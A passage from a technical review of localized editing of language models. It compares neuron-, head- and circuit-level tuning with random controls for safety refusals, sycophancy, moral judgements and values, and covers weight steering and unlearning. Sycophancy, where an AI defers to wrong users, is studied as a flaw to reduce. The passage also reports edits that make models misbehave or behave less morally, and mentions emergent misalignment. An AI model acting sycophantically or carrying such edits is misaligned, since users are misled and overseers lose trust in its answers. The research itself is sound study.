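The circuit's advantage over random rows varied much more with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. In single runs, fine-tuning the circuit gave an attack success rate of 0.6% on Llama, compared with 6.9% for random rows, and 7.6% on Mistral, compared with 37.7%. On Qwen, both gave a rate of zero, but the model with the fine-tuned circuit refused 17.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% for the model with fine-tuned random rows.

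The control also helps to explain the side effects. After supervised training, these shares of harmless XSTest prompts got a refusal, in percent:

| Model | Before | LoRA without a mask | Refusal circuit | Random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.8 | 18.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.2 | 28.4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.8 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Fine-tuning random rows kept over-refusal about as low as fine-tuning the circuit did, so the low rate seems to come from changing few weights. Choosing the right weights mainly increased refusals of harmful requests.

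### Random controls in models that take images and sound

Two studies of multimodal models found that the location of the trained neurons had a larger effect. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that respond to harm in both images and text and are shared between English and at least one other language. They trained only these neurons, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, on English examples and tested the model in ten languages. In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) chose neurons that respond to harm in text, images and audio, and trained about 0.05% of the parameters.

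Both teams compared their selection with the same number of random neurons, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The first three models in this table are from *One Anchor for All* and the last two from *SafeNexus*. All figures are attack success rates in percent:

| Model | Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Harm mainly in the image | 30.1 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 4.9 |
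| | Harm mainly in the text | 29.3 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Harm mainly in the image | 23.6 | 13.5 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 5.7 |
| | Harm mainly in the text | 16.2 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Harm mainly in the image | 30.7 | 17.7 | 14.8 | 19.3 | 10.0 |
| | Harm mainly in the text | 19.6 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Omni-SafetyBench | 29.1 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 21.0 | 4.6 |
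| | Lingua-SafetyBench | 29.7 | 18.9 | 19.6 | 25.1 | 12.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | Omni-SafetyBench | 27.7 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| | Lingua-SafetyBench | 33.7 | 20.2 | 18.4 | 28.5 | 10.2 |

The selected neurons did best in every row. Random neurons achieved 49% to 63% of the selected neurons' improvement in the first study and 22% to 38% in the second. The two studies share several researchers and use very similar methods, so they are not fully independent. Shi, Shen and colleagues list only one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

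Fine-tuning only the selected neurons also beats full fine-tuning, which is surprising because full fine-tuning could make exactly the same changes. One possible reason is that the restriction helps the model generalize. Full fine-tuning on English examples might adjust many weights that matter only for English, whereas changes to neurons shared across languages can carry over to other languages.

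Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*. They report that some neurons, which they call interference neurons, hinder safety improvements if developers train them along with everything else. Their method, Targeted Neuron Tuning, uses a gradient-based score to find the neurons that a given kind of attack exploits, and trains only those. Several kinds of attack exploit some of the same neurons, which are called "universal" neurons. They report safe answers in more than 90% of tests, and close to 100% in some, with general performance preserved.

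Another possible explanation is that the baselines were poorly tuned. Shi, Shen and colleagues describe their settings as matched, but matched settings can be unfair because full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower learning rate than LoRA. One result in *SafeEvo* raises this concern. With DPO on Llama, LoRA without a mask had an attack success rate of 17.0%, much worse than the 6.9% for random rows. The LoRA run could have changed those same rows and many others, so it did not lack capacity. Either its training settings were unsuitable or its changes generalized badly.

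### SAILS: choosing where LoRA starts

SAILS uses directions in the model's state instead of individual neurons. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that LoRA has difficulty finding the directions for safety because single neurons mix unrelated concepts. They therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the state as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the state, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as personal information or moral judgement.

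SAILS selects the features whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe answers. It reduces their directions to 16 perpendicular ones and uses these as the starting columns of LoRA's matrix $B$, which determines the directions in which the update can change the layer's output. Training then proceeds as usual and can change $B$.

With SAILS, the share of safe answers on the main test was 96.8% for Gemma-2-2B, 99.6% for Gemma-2-9B and 99.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The shares were 87.6%, 92.4% and 92.0% with ordinary LoRA, and 89.2%, 92.2% and 92.8% with full fine-tuning. SAILS also did slightly better than the developers' instruction-tuned versions of these models. It trained about 0.2% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

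The improvement came from the starting point, not from confining the model to the safety directions. On Gemma-2-2B, adding a penalty for states outside those directions lowered the share of safe answers from 96.8% to 95.2%. SAILS is therefore weaker evidence for local editing than Safety Circuit Alignment. Starting $B$ from random directions of the same size would show whether the safety features matter or a different starting point is enough.

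Wang, Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using features. If safety depends on $r$ independent directions, subtracting the average unsafe state from the average safe one recovers only one of them. The error, measured as the distance between the projections onto the true and recovered subspaces, is then $\sqrt{r-1}$ however much data one collects. A good enough autoencoder can reduce the error towards zero by recovering each direction separately. The argument is correct under their assumptions, but the limit applies only to a single difference vector, not to methods that extract several directions from ordinary activations.

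### How the judge and the test prompts affect the results

The ranking of methods can depend on which model judges the answers. With Qwen3Guard, the main judge Behrouzi and colleagues used, NeST's attack success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower than LoRA's. With Llama Guard 3, the average rates were 3.9% for NeST, 4.4% for LoRA and 3.2% for full fine-tuning, so NeST's lead over LoRA almost disappeared. On Qwen2.5-7B the order reversed, from 0.6% for NeST and 19.2% for LoRA with Qwen3Guard to 8.1% for NeST and 1.9% for LoRA with Llama Guard 3.

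Shi, Shen and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with human ratings on 1,280 answers and found 93% agreement. That agreement is high enough to confirm the large drops in harmful answers, but some of the gaps between training methods are smaller than the 7% disagreement.

Some tests of over-refusal are also easier than others. Models tuned with NeST refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but these prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples. Few such questions resemble a dangerous request, as "How do I kill the mould in my shower?" does. After tuning, the average score also fell from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU and from 74.0% to 69.1% on a science exam.

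XSTest is a harder test because it pairs its harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones in similar wording. After supervised training of the refusal circuit, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 62.0% of the harmful prompts, only slightly fewer than the 64.5% before training. LoRA without a mask reduced the rate to 50.5%. Circuit training also left a higher rate than LoRA on Qwen (47.5% against 30.5%) and Mistral (51.0% against 40.0%).

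The circuit therefore avoided over-refusal partly by letting through harmful requests that look harmless. For the cleaning-products assistant, an example would be a request for a gas recipe phrased like a question about storage. With DPO, the circuit answered fewer of these requests than LoRA did on Llama and Mistral. On Qwen, LoRA answered only 1.0% of them, compared with 36.0% for the circuit, but LoRA also refused 34.8% of the harmless prompts.

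The models in these experiments were small by current standards. Behrouzi and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion weights, and the largest model tested with SN-Tune, Safety Circuit Alignment, SAILS and the two multimodal methods had 13 billion. None was a mixture-of-experts model, the type in which Qi and colleagues found the weights most important for safety in different layers.

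## Changing sycophancy, ethics and personal values

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user who is wrong. Sycophancy is harder to edit than refusal because the right response depends on the facts and not just on the topic. Suppose the cleaning-products assistant warns a user not to mix bleach with vinegar, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." The assistant should repeat the warning. But it should back down if the warning was mistaken, so an edit that made it keep its answer whenever a user objected would also make it keep wrong answers. Moral judgements and values are harder still to edit because people often disagree about the right answer.

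### Two ways of giving in

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In the first, the model defers to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". In the second, the model abandons its answer after the user objects.

One study tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already showed deference, and a claim attributed to a professor influenced them more than one from an unreliable source. The base models rarely gave up an answer after an objection that gave no reason, but every version with further training did so. An edit that removes one kind of sycophancy may therefore not affect the other.

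Yao and colleagues also separate how strongly a claim influences the model from how firmly the model held its answer. For a correct answer $a$ and a suggested wrong answer $x$, they define

$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the same question without and with the suggestion. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1, the gap is about 2.1, and a push of 1.5 doesn't change the answer. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 the gap is only 0.7, and the same push does.

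An edit could therefore reduce the number of changed answers by making the model more confident, even if users' claims still influenced it as much as before. Most studies of editing report only how often answers change, which doesn't show whether the edit increased the model's confidence or reduced the influence of users' claims.

### Pinpoint tuning of attention heads

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, studied the second kind of sycophancy. They asked a model a question and replied to its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chat version of Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake in 99.9% of cases and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 81.1%.

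To find the attention heads responsible, they used path patching, which works much like the activation patching that other researchers used to find safety neurons:

1. Run the model on a conversation in which the user disagrees, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it again with the user saying "I do think that is true" instead.
3. Copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and keep all the other heads' outputs as they were.
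4. Measure how much less the model now favours "Apologies" over "Yes" as the start of its reply.

About 4% of the attention heads had a noticeable effect. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages reduced the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. These heads also attended more to the user's challenge than other heads did, with an average attention score of 0.46 compared with 0.15.

Pinpoint tuning then trains only the selected heads (64 of them in Llama-2-13B) and freezes everything else. The training conversations include both kinds of challenge. The model learns to keep its answer when it was right, and to apologize and correct itself when it was wrong. These are the results for Llama-2-13B, in percent:

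| Training | Declines to apologize | Keeps a correct answer | School mathematics | Reasoning (StrategyQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 | 64.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 | 60.9 |
| LoRA | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 | 66.0 |
| 64 selected heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 | 65.3 |
| 64 random heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | not reported | not reported |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 86.3 | 86.2 | 36.9 | 66.7 |

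Full fine-tuning damaged other abilities, and in Mistral-7B it reduced the reasoning score from 65.8% to 8.2%. But LoRA, which wasn't restricted to selected heads, preserved general ability in Llama-2-13B at least as well as pinpoint tuning did. The damage therefore came from this particular full fine-tuning run, and it can be avoided without knowing where sycophancy is located.

Training the random heads produced 84% of the selected heads' improvement on the first measure and 81% on the second. The results for random heads varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points on the first measure over five runs. The accuracy of the model's final answers after the challenge was even closer, at 47.6% for the selected heads and 45.9% for the random ones. As with safety training, training any small part of the network on suitable examples gave much of the benefit.

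The improvement hardly carried over to a different kind of sycophancy. On older tests in which a user states an opinion about politics, philosophy or language research, the original Llama-2-13B chose the answer matching the user's view 83.5% of the time. Pinpoint tuning reduced this to 81.3% and full fine-tuning to 80.7%.

### Neurons chosen with a sparse autoencoder

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in the MLP layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran existing sparse autoencoders on the input to selected MLP layers, then trained a probe on the resulting features to tell sycophantic answers from neutral ones. They used the autoencoder's decoder to convert the probe's weights into a score for each "neuron". They then trained only the highest-scoring neurons, about 3% of the total, using a gradient mask like those used for safety neurons.

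The decoded scores have one entry for each number in the model's state, so the "neurons" selected here are positions in that state, not the MLP hidden units the word usually refers to. For each selected position, the method trains the weights that read it into the MLP layer and those that write to it, so the trained set includes some weights from every hidden unit in the layer.

O'Brien and colleagues compared this with a version whose probe used the raw inputs instead of the autoencoder's features, and with their own rerun of pinpoint tuning. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that matched the user's opinion, in percent:

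| Model | Topic | Before | Autoencoder probe | Raw-input probe | Pinpoint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Language research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 89.8 |
| | Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 54.0 | 90.4 |
| | Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Language research | 98.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 98.7 |
| | Philosophy | 98.7 | 60.8 | 69.6 | 99.3 |
| | Politics | 74.2 | 86.1 | 92.2 | 74.0 |

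The paper's discussion reports a reduction on all three topics, but the scores for politics rose in both models. In the smaller model, the scores for the other two topics fell to almost exactly 50%, which is also what a model would score by guessing between two answers. A model that had stopped considering the user's opinion should score about 50% on politics too. The edit might instead have changed how the model chooses between the options, for example by making it favor a certain wording or position. Swapping the order of the options would help to test this.

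Results on other tests were also mixed. A "mirroring" score, which measures how far a model's position shifts towards the user's, fell from 4.4 to 2.7 in the smaller model and from 4.3 to 1.8 in the larger. But both models also became more accepting of delusional statements. The raw-input probe did better than the autoencoder on several tests of the larger model, so the autoencoder wasn't clearly a better way to choose what to train. The researchers reported no results for randomly selected neurons or for general ability.

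### One matrix, or several modes?

In 2026, Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, made a much stronger claim about location. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, a single MLP matrix was reported to carry the behaviour. The method relies on the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_j s_j\, a_j b_j^T$$

Here $a_j$ and $b_j$ are vectors of length 1, and $s_j$ is the size of the piece. Noël shrinks the dominant part of this sum in one layer. For example, if the largest piece has size 10, reducing it by a tenth subtracts $a_1 b_1^T$ from the matrix. The method needs no training and no examples of sycophancy. Noël uses a signal-to-noise measure, calculated from the weights, to choose the layer and to determine how large the change can safely be.

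Shrinking this part steadily reduced sycophancy on forced-choice questions, and enlarging it made models sycophantic on neutral prompts. In Gemma-4-E2B, a small edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, but stronger edits harmed models' abilities. This harm is unsurprising because the largest piece of a matrix contributes to its output on many kinds of text. The experiments show that the matrix can control sycophancy, but they don't rule out that other parts of the network can too.

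Experiments on activations suggest that attention heads are a better target than MLP layers for reducing sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B would abandon a correct answer. The probes worked well almost everywhere, with up to 97.3% accuracy in Gemma's MLP layers. They then steered the models along the directions the probes had found. Steering a few attention heads raised accuracy after a challenge from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama. Steering MLP layers gave 39.6% in Gemma and 39.8% in Llama, worse than adding random directions there (45.1% and 42.0%). A probe can therefore detect sycophancy in layers where steering does little to reduce it.

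Noël's result may still be compatible with that of Genadi and colleagues. Genadi and colleagues challenged a model after it had answered, whereas Noël used forced-choice questions to measure deference to users' opinions. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that these behaviours arise at different stages of training, so they could depend on different parts of the network. Changing probe directions is also different from changing the dominant part of a weight matrix, even within the same layer.

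Sycophancy may have further subdivisions. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, proposed three modes, in which a model agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, with a system prompt for each mode and a neutral one for comparison. The answers were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that saw only the text identified the condition 57.8% of the time. But from layer 14 onwards, a probe on the model's activations identified the condition every time.

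Different system prompts could make activations easy to separate even if the model produced its agreement in the same way each time. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the system prompts and used situations designed to provoke each mode. A probe still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the situations might explain some of this accuracy. They use the psychological names only as convenient labels.

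Their evidence for separate components is weaker than their evidence for separate activation patterns. They examined 96 attention heads and found 26 that mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two, but none specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. All three modes shared a dominant direction and many of the same heads. Removing the most important warm-mode heads together disrupted less than 5% of the layer's effect.

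Adding a mode's directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. The model seems to be able to produce the same agreement in several ways, which makes it harder for a small edit to eliminate any of the three modes, although an edit to their shared direction might weaken them all.

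### Editing moral choices

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) apply fact-editing methods to moral choices by treating the situation as the subject and the choice as the object. They call this Behavior Editing. In one example, about a student discussing a group project, the edit changes the model's answer to "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" so that the model either gives teammates credit or exaggerates its own work. A second version of the method edits the model's judgment of someone else's action.

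BehaviorBench is a benchmark of 1,001 scenarios drawn from ten datasets and arranged in three tiers. The first tier covers everyday social norms, the second has moral questions with fairly clear answers, and the third presents dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should end the life of a dying patient who can no longer speak. The study that introduced BehaviorBench edited nine open models with ROME and with a form of fine-tuning restricted to particular weights, and compared these methods with putting the new behaviour in the prompt. Both kinds of weight edit worked well, whether the aim was to make a model behave better or worse.

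Huang and colleagues then tested whether one edit also changed the model's answers to other moral questions. They report extensive shifts across all three tiers, again in both directions. The weight edits generally had more effect than the prompts. Judgements about justice and virtue changed most easily, while those about duties were more stable.

They interpret these shifts as changes in the model's overall moral alignment. But their definition of a successful edit requires the model's answers to all other inputs to stay the same, so by that standard a broad shift is a failure of specificity. A drop in score to about 50% might also show only that the edit made one answer more likely everywhere. The benchmark's datasets contain roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, so a model that called every action wrong would get about that score. A score well below 50% would be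 better evidence that the model's judgements had reversed.

These weight edits barely changed scores on ordinary tests. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on yes-or-no knowledge questions fell from 62.2% to between 61.0% and 61.8%, and its school mathematics score stayed close to the original 99.6%. That score is far above what this model usually achieves in mathematics, so the test may have been too lenient to detect damage.

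Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, tested how well edited moral judgements carry over to new wordings. Their benchmark has more than 1,200 edits based on four ethical theories. One changes the word that completes a sentence about cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". These are the results for GPT-2 XL on the 1,200 more specific actions, in percent:

| Method | Edited sentence | Same action in other words | Same action with a different verb phrase |
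|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63 | 16 | 18 |
| ROME | 100 | 27 | 79 |
| LoRA | 100 | 86 | 93 |

ROME takes its key from the last token of the phrase describing the action. Changing "demonstrates" to "exemplifies" leaves that phrase intact, but changing "cheating on an exam" to "committing academic dishonesty" removes it. The edit mostly makes the model associate a particular phrase with a particular word, whereas a model that really classed cheating as creative would do so under either description.

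Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did better than ROME because moral judgements are spread more widely across the weights than facts are. The test can't establish this, because ROME's dependence on one phrase is enough to explain the gap. Their checks on neighbouring actions provide little evidence about specificity, because they showed almost no change under any method. LoRA's high scores measure only which word completes a sentence, not whether the model would advise a student differently or act differently itself.

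### Expressed values and the neurons behind them

Research on personal values usually starts from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges values such as security, achievement and benevolence in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to support each other, while opposite ones tend to conflict. Two methods look for neurons associated with these values, and both change activations, not weights.

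ValueLocate, from *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), compares neuron activations on text expressing opposite sides of a value. It selects the neurons whose activations differ most, and changing those activations shifts the values the model expresses. NeVA, from *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026), also alters selected neurons, but is designed to avoid "value leakage", in which strengthening one value also strengthens others. It reduced leakage compared with earlier steering methods, and most of the remaining leakage affected related values.

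Whether such an intervention could become a permanent weight edit depends on the rule it applies. Constant scaling can be built in by rescaling the neuron's writing vector. Adding a fixed amount to the activation is equivalent to adding a constant vector to the layer's output. But no fixed writing vector can reproduce a rule that sets an activation to zero when it is positive and leaves it alone when it is negative, because the vector would have to be zero in the first case and unchanged in the second. Building in a conditional rule like this would require changing how the layer computes, for example by adding neurons.

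A changed answer to a values questionnaire is also limited evidence that a model's values have changed. Suppose an edit makes a model rate "helping others" as more important. If its values had changed, it should give different advice when helping someone requires sacrifice, choose differently in tasks that never mention values, and answer consistently when the rating scale is reversed. If only the rating changes, the edit may simply have made a high number or an approving phrase more likely.

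Leakage is ambiguous for a similar reason. A person who came to care more about the welfare of friends would probably care somewhat more about strangers too, and Schwartz's theory predicts this kind of connection. An edit that raised one value without changing its closest neighbours would be precise, but it might have changed only the model's vocabulary.

### Contrastive weight steering

A rival approach doesn't try to find where a behaviour is located. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Fierro and Roger fine-tune two copies of a model on small datasets, one showing the desired behaviour and the other showing its opposite. For sycophancy, one copy would learn to correct mistaken users and the other to agree with them. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ for those of the two copies, the new model is

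$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + k\left[(\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0)\right] = \theta_0 + k\,(\theta_+ - \theta_-)$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the change. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever both copies learned, such as the topic and style of the training examples. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in the first copy and 0.52 in the second. With $k = 1$, the new value is 0.54. A weight that rose by 0.03 in both copies would go back to its original value. The result can still change weights throughout the network, since nothing limits the edit to particular layers or neurons.

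Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy and, in separate experiments, to make models misbehave. It could often change behaviour in unfamiliar situations more than activation steering could before the model's general abilities declined. This may be because the effect of changed weights can vary with the input, unlike that of an ordinary steering vector.

They also used it to repair models that had become more sycophantic, or less willing to refuse harmful requests, after fine-tuning for a specific task. Adding a contrastive direction partly reversed these changes while keeping the improvement on the task. Training on narrow data can also cause much broader misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. Early results suggest that comparing a fine-tuned model's weight changes with a direction for harmful behaviour could help detect it.

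Contrastive weight steering requires two rounds of training and assumes that weight changes roughly add up, an assumption that becomes less reliable as $k$ grows. It also doesn't produce a short list of changed weights to inspect. But its results on sycophancy seriously challenge the case for local edits, because they show that a developer can shift a behaviour without first finding the heads, neurons or matrix that produce it.

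## Whether knowing the location tells you where to edit

Anyone who locates a behaviour and then edits it there relies on three separate claims: that the model uses the located component to produce the behaviour, that editing the component changes the behaviour, and that the component is the best place to edit. Researchers can check the first claim by disabling the component and the second by trying the edit. To show that the component is the best place, they also need to make equally careful edits elsewhere.

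An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layer that supplied the original one, because every layer adds to the same running state. Suppose that after "The Space Needle is in", layer 5 adds 3 units towards "Seattle" and layer 9 adds nothing relevant. An edit that makes layer 9 add 4 units towards "Paris" changes the answer, even though layer 5 still adds 3 units towards "Seattle".

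### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

ROME edits a middle layer partly because causal tracing showed the largest average effects there across many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) individually examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing is a good guide to where to edit, ROME should work best on each fact at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strongest.

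They measured an edit's success by how far it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9. Tracing measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back when the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers were restored.

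In GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default. Facts with a stronger tracing effect were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all nine layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

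ROME's high scores left tracing little to explain, however. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. To see whether the result depended on this set-up, Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on weight changes. They applied all four methods to the original task and to four variants:

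- **Tracing reversal** raises the probability of the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject.
- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of the correct answer.
- **Fact amplification** raises the probability of the correct answer.
- **Fact forcing** also raises the probability of the correct answer, but on a prompt whose subject is hidden by noise, as in causal tracing.

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The only partial success was fact forcing by fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. This effect was statistically significant, but fact forcing has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer for each fact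 from its tracing results.

The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for scores on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero. All these tests used short English statements and models with at most six billion weights.

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong about which components matter. Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better when it edits there than at other tokens. To explain their results, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit to one layer can then override what several others contribute, as in the Space Needle example. They find this puzzling too, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that layers are not interchangeable.

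### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they located the behavior correctly. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning with an existing method for making models more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, and selects the 16 heads whose activations best separate truthful answers from false ones. It then shifts each selected head's output towards its average for truthful answers.

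On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, shifting the selected heads worked far better than shifting 16 random sets of heads ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$). This is weaker evidence that truthfulness has a location than it looks, because the method uses the same activations to select heads and to calculate how to shift them. If a head's activations barely separate truthful answers from false ones, the calculated shift is mostly noise, and a better shift at that head might have worked.

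Wang and Veitch therefore used a preference method similar to DPO to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Their edit changes the state $r$ after an attention layer to

$$r' = r + (a\cdot o)\sum_{h\in H} W_h b_h$$

where $o$ is the combined output of all the layer's heads, $H$ is the chosen set, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the state. Training finds the vectors $b_h$, which set the direction of the change, and $a$, which sets its strength on each prompt.

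Training edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as unrestricted training of the output matrices in every attention layer, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the unrestricted training, although none of the five heads had an accurate probe.

These edits are less local than they sound, because $a$ reads the output of every head in the layer and only the writing is confined to the chosen heads. The study also covers only one behaviour in one model. Still, it shows that a successful edit can be very weak evidence that the model normally uses the edited part. This objection doesn't apply to experiments that disable a part, such as Zhao and colleagues' test of safety neurons, because those remove something the model was already using.

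### Unlearning when the location is known

Location might matter more for unlearning, where the aim is to remove knowledge rather than override it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The models had to forget 10% of the answers and keep the rest.

In the first experiment, the researchers used three localization methods to rank the writing vectors of the MLP neurons, and trained only the top 10%. They scored the balance between forgetting and keeping over the whole course of training, where higher is better. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the vectors these methods chose gave scores from 0.491 to 0.525, and training random vectors gave 0.529. In OLMo-2-7B, the scores were 0.508 to 0.542 for the methods and 0.582 for random vectors.

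The localization methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors. The second experiment removed this possibility by putting the knowledge in a known place:

1. Train the whole model on the answers it should keep.
2. Choose a random 10% of the writing vectors, and train only those on the answers it should later forget.
3. Unlearn those answers by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

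Even when the location was known, training the right vectors had no clear advantage over training the wrong ones. The researchers tried four unlearning methods on both models, with five runs each, and every difference had a p-value above 0.3. With one widely used method, Llama scored 0.619 with the right vectors and 0.625 with the wrong ones.

A perfect edit existed in the right place, since resetting those vectors to their values before step 2 would have restored the earlier model exactly. But unlearning methods adjust weights according to the model's outputs, and many different weight changes can produce similar outputs. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also trained each MLP layer to match its output in the earlier model, a much more specific target. Editing the wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as editing the right ones. With only five runs, a small advantage from editing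 the right vectors could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have shown up.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *LACUNA* and reached a more favourable view of localization. They divided invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Shares of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorize the people's personal details reliably. During further training, text about a group's personal details could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. The models then had to forget three groups and remember the other three.

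Because the researchers fixed the location in advance, they could check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. Their precision score is the probability that a random weight from the right set shows more sign of editing than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. They compared three existing methods with an "oracle" that could change only the right weights. These are the results for email addresses in the model with one billion weights:

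| Method | Precision | Tokens still correct in addresses to forget (%) | Tokens correct in answers to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex, which trains modules chosen by their gradients | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO, which trains the model to avoid the old answers | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

The low precision scores are partly a result of the design. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices, so it could hardly pick out individual weights scattered at random. The scores show that a model can stop giving an answer even if the edit wasn't aimed at the weights that learned it. In the seven-billion-weight model, MemFlex had a precision of 0.500 but reduced the correct tokens to 1.6%, the same as the oracle. However, after the MemFlex edit, the model gave almost no probability to the answers it should have kept, compared with 99.9%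 for the oracle. SimNPO lowered the same model's MMLU score by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the oracle.

After Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on different personal data, the oracle's models leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses. SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licences.

These results don't show that the right weights made the difference, because LACUNA didn't test a version of the oracle that trains a random set of weights of the same size. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods. Lee, Hwang and colleagues did include a random set and found no benefit from the right location, but they didn't test whether forgotten answers came back after further training. Location may matter for erasing knowledge permanently even if it doesn't matter for suppressing it. Running the oracle's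 training on random weights, followed by the same recovery test, would help settle whether it does.

### Editing where the model looks up a fact

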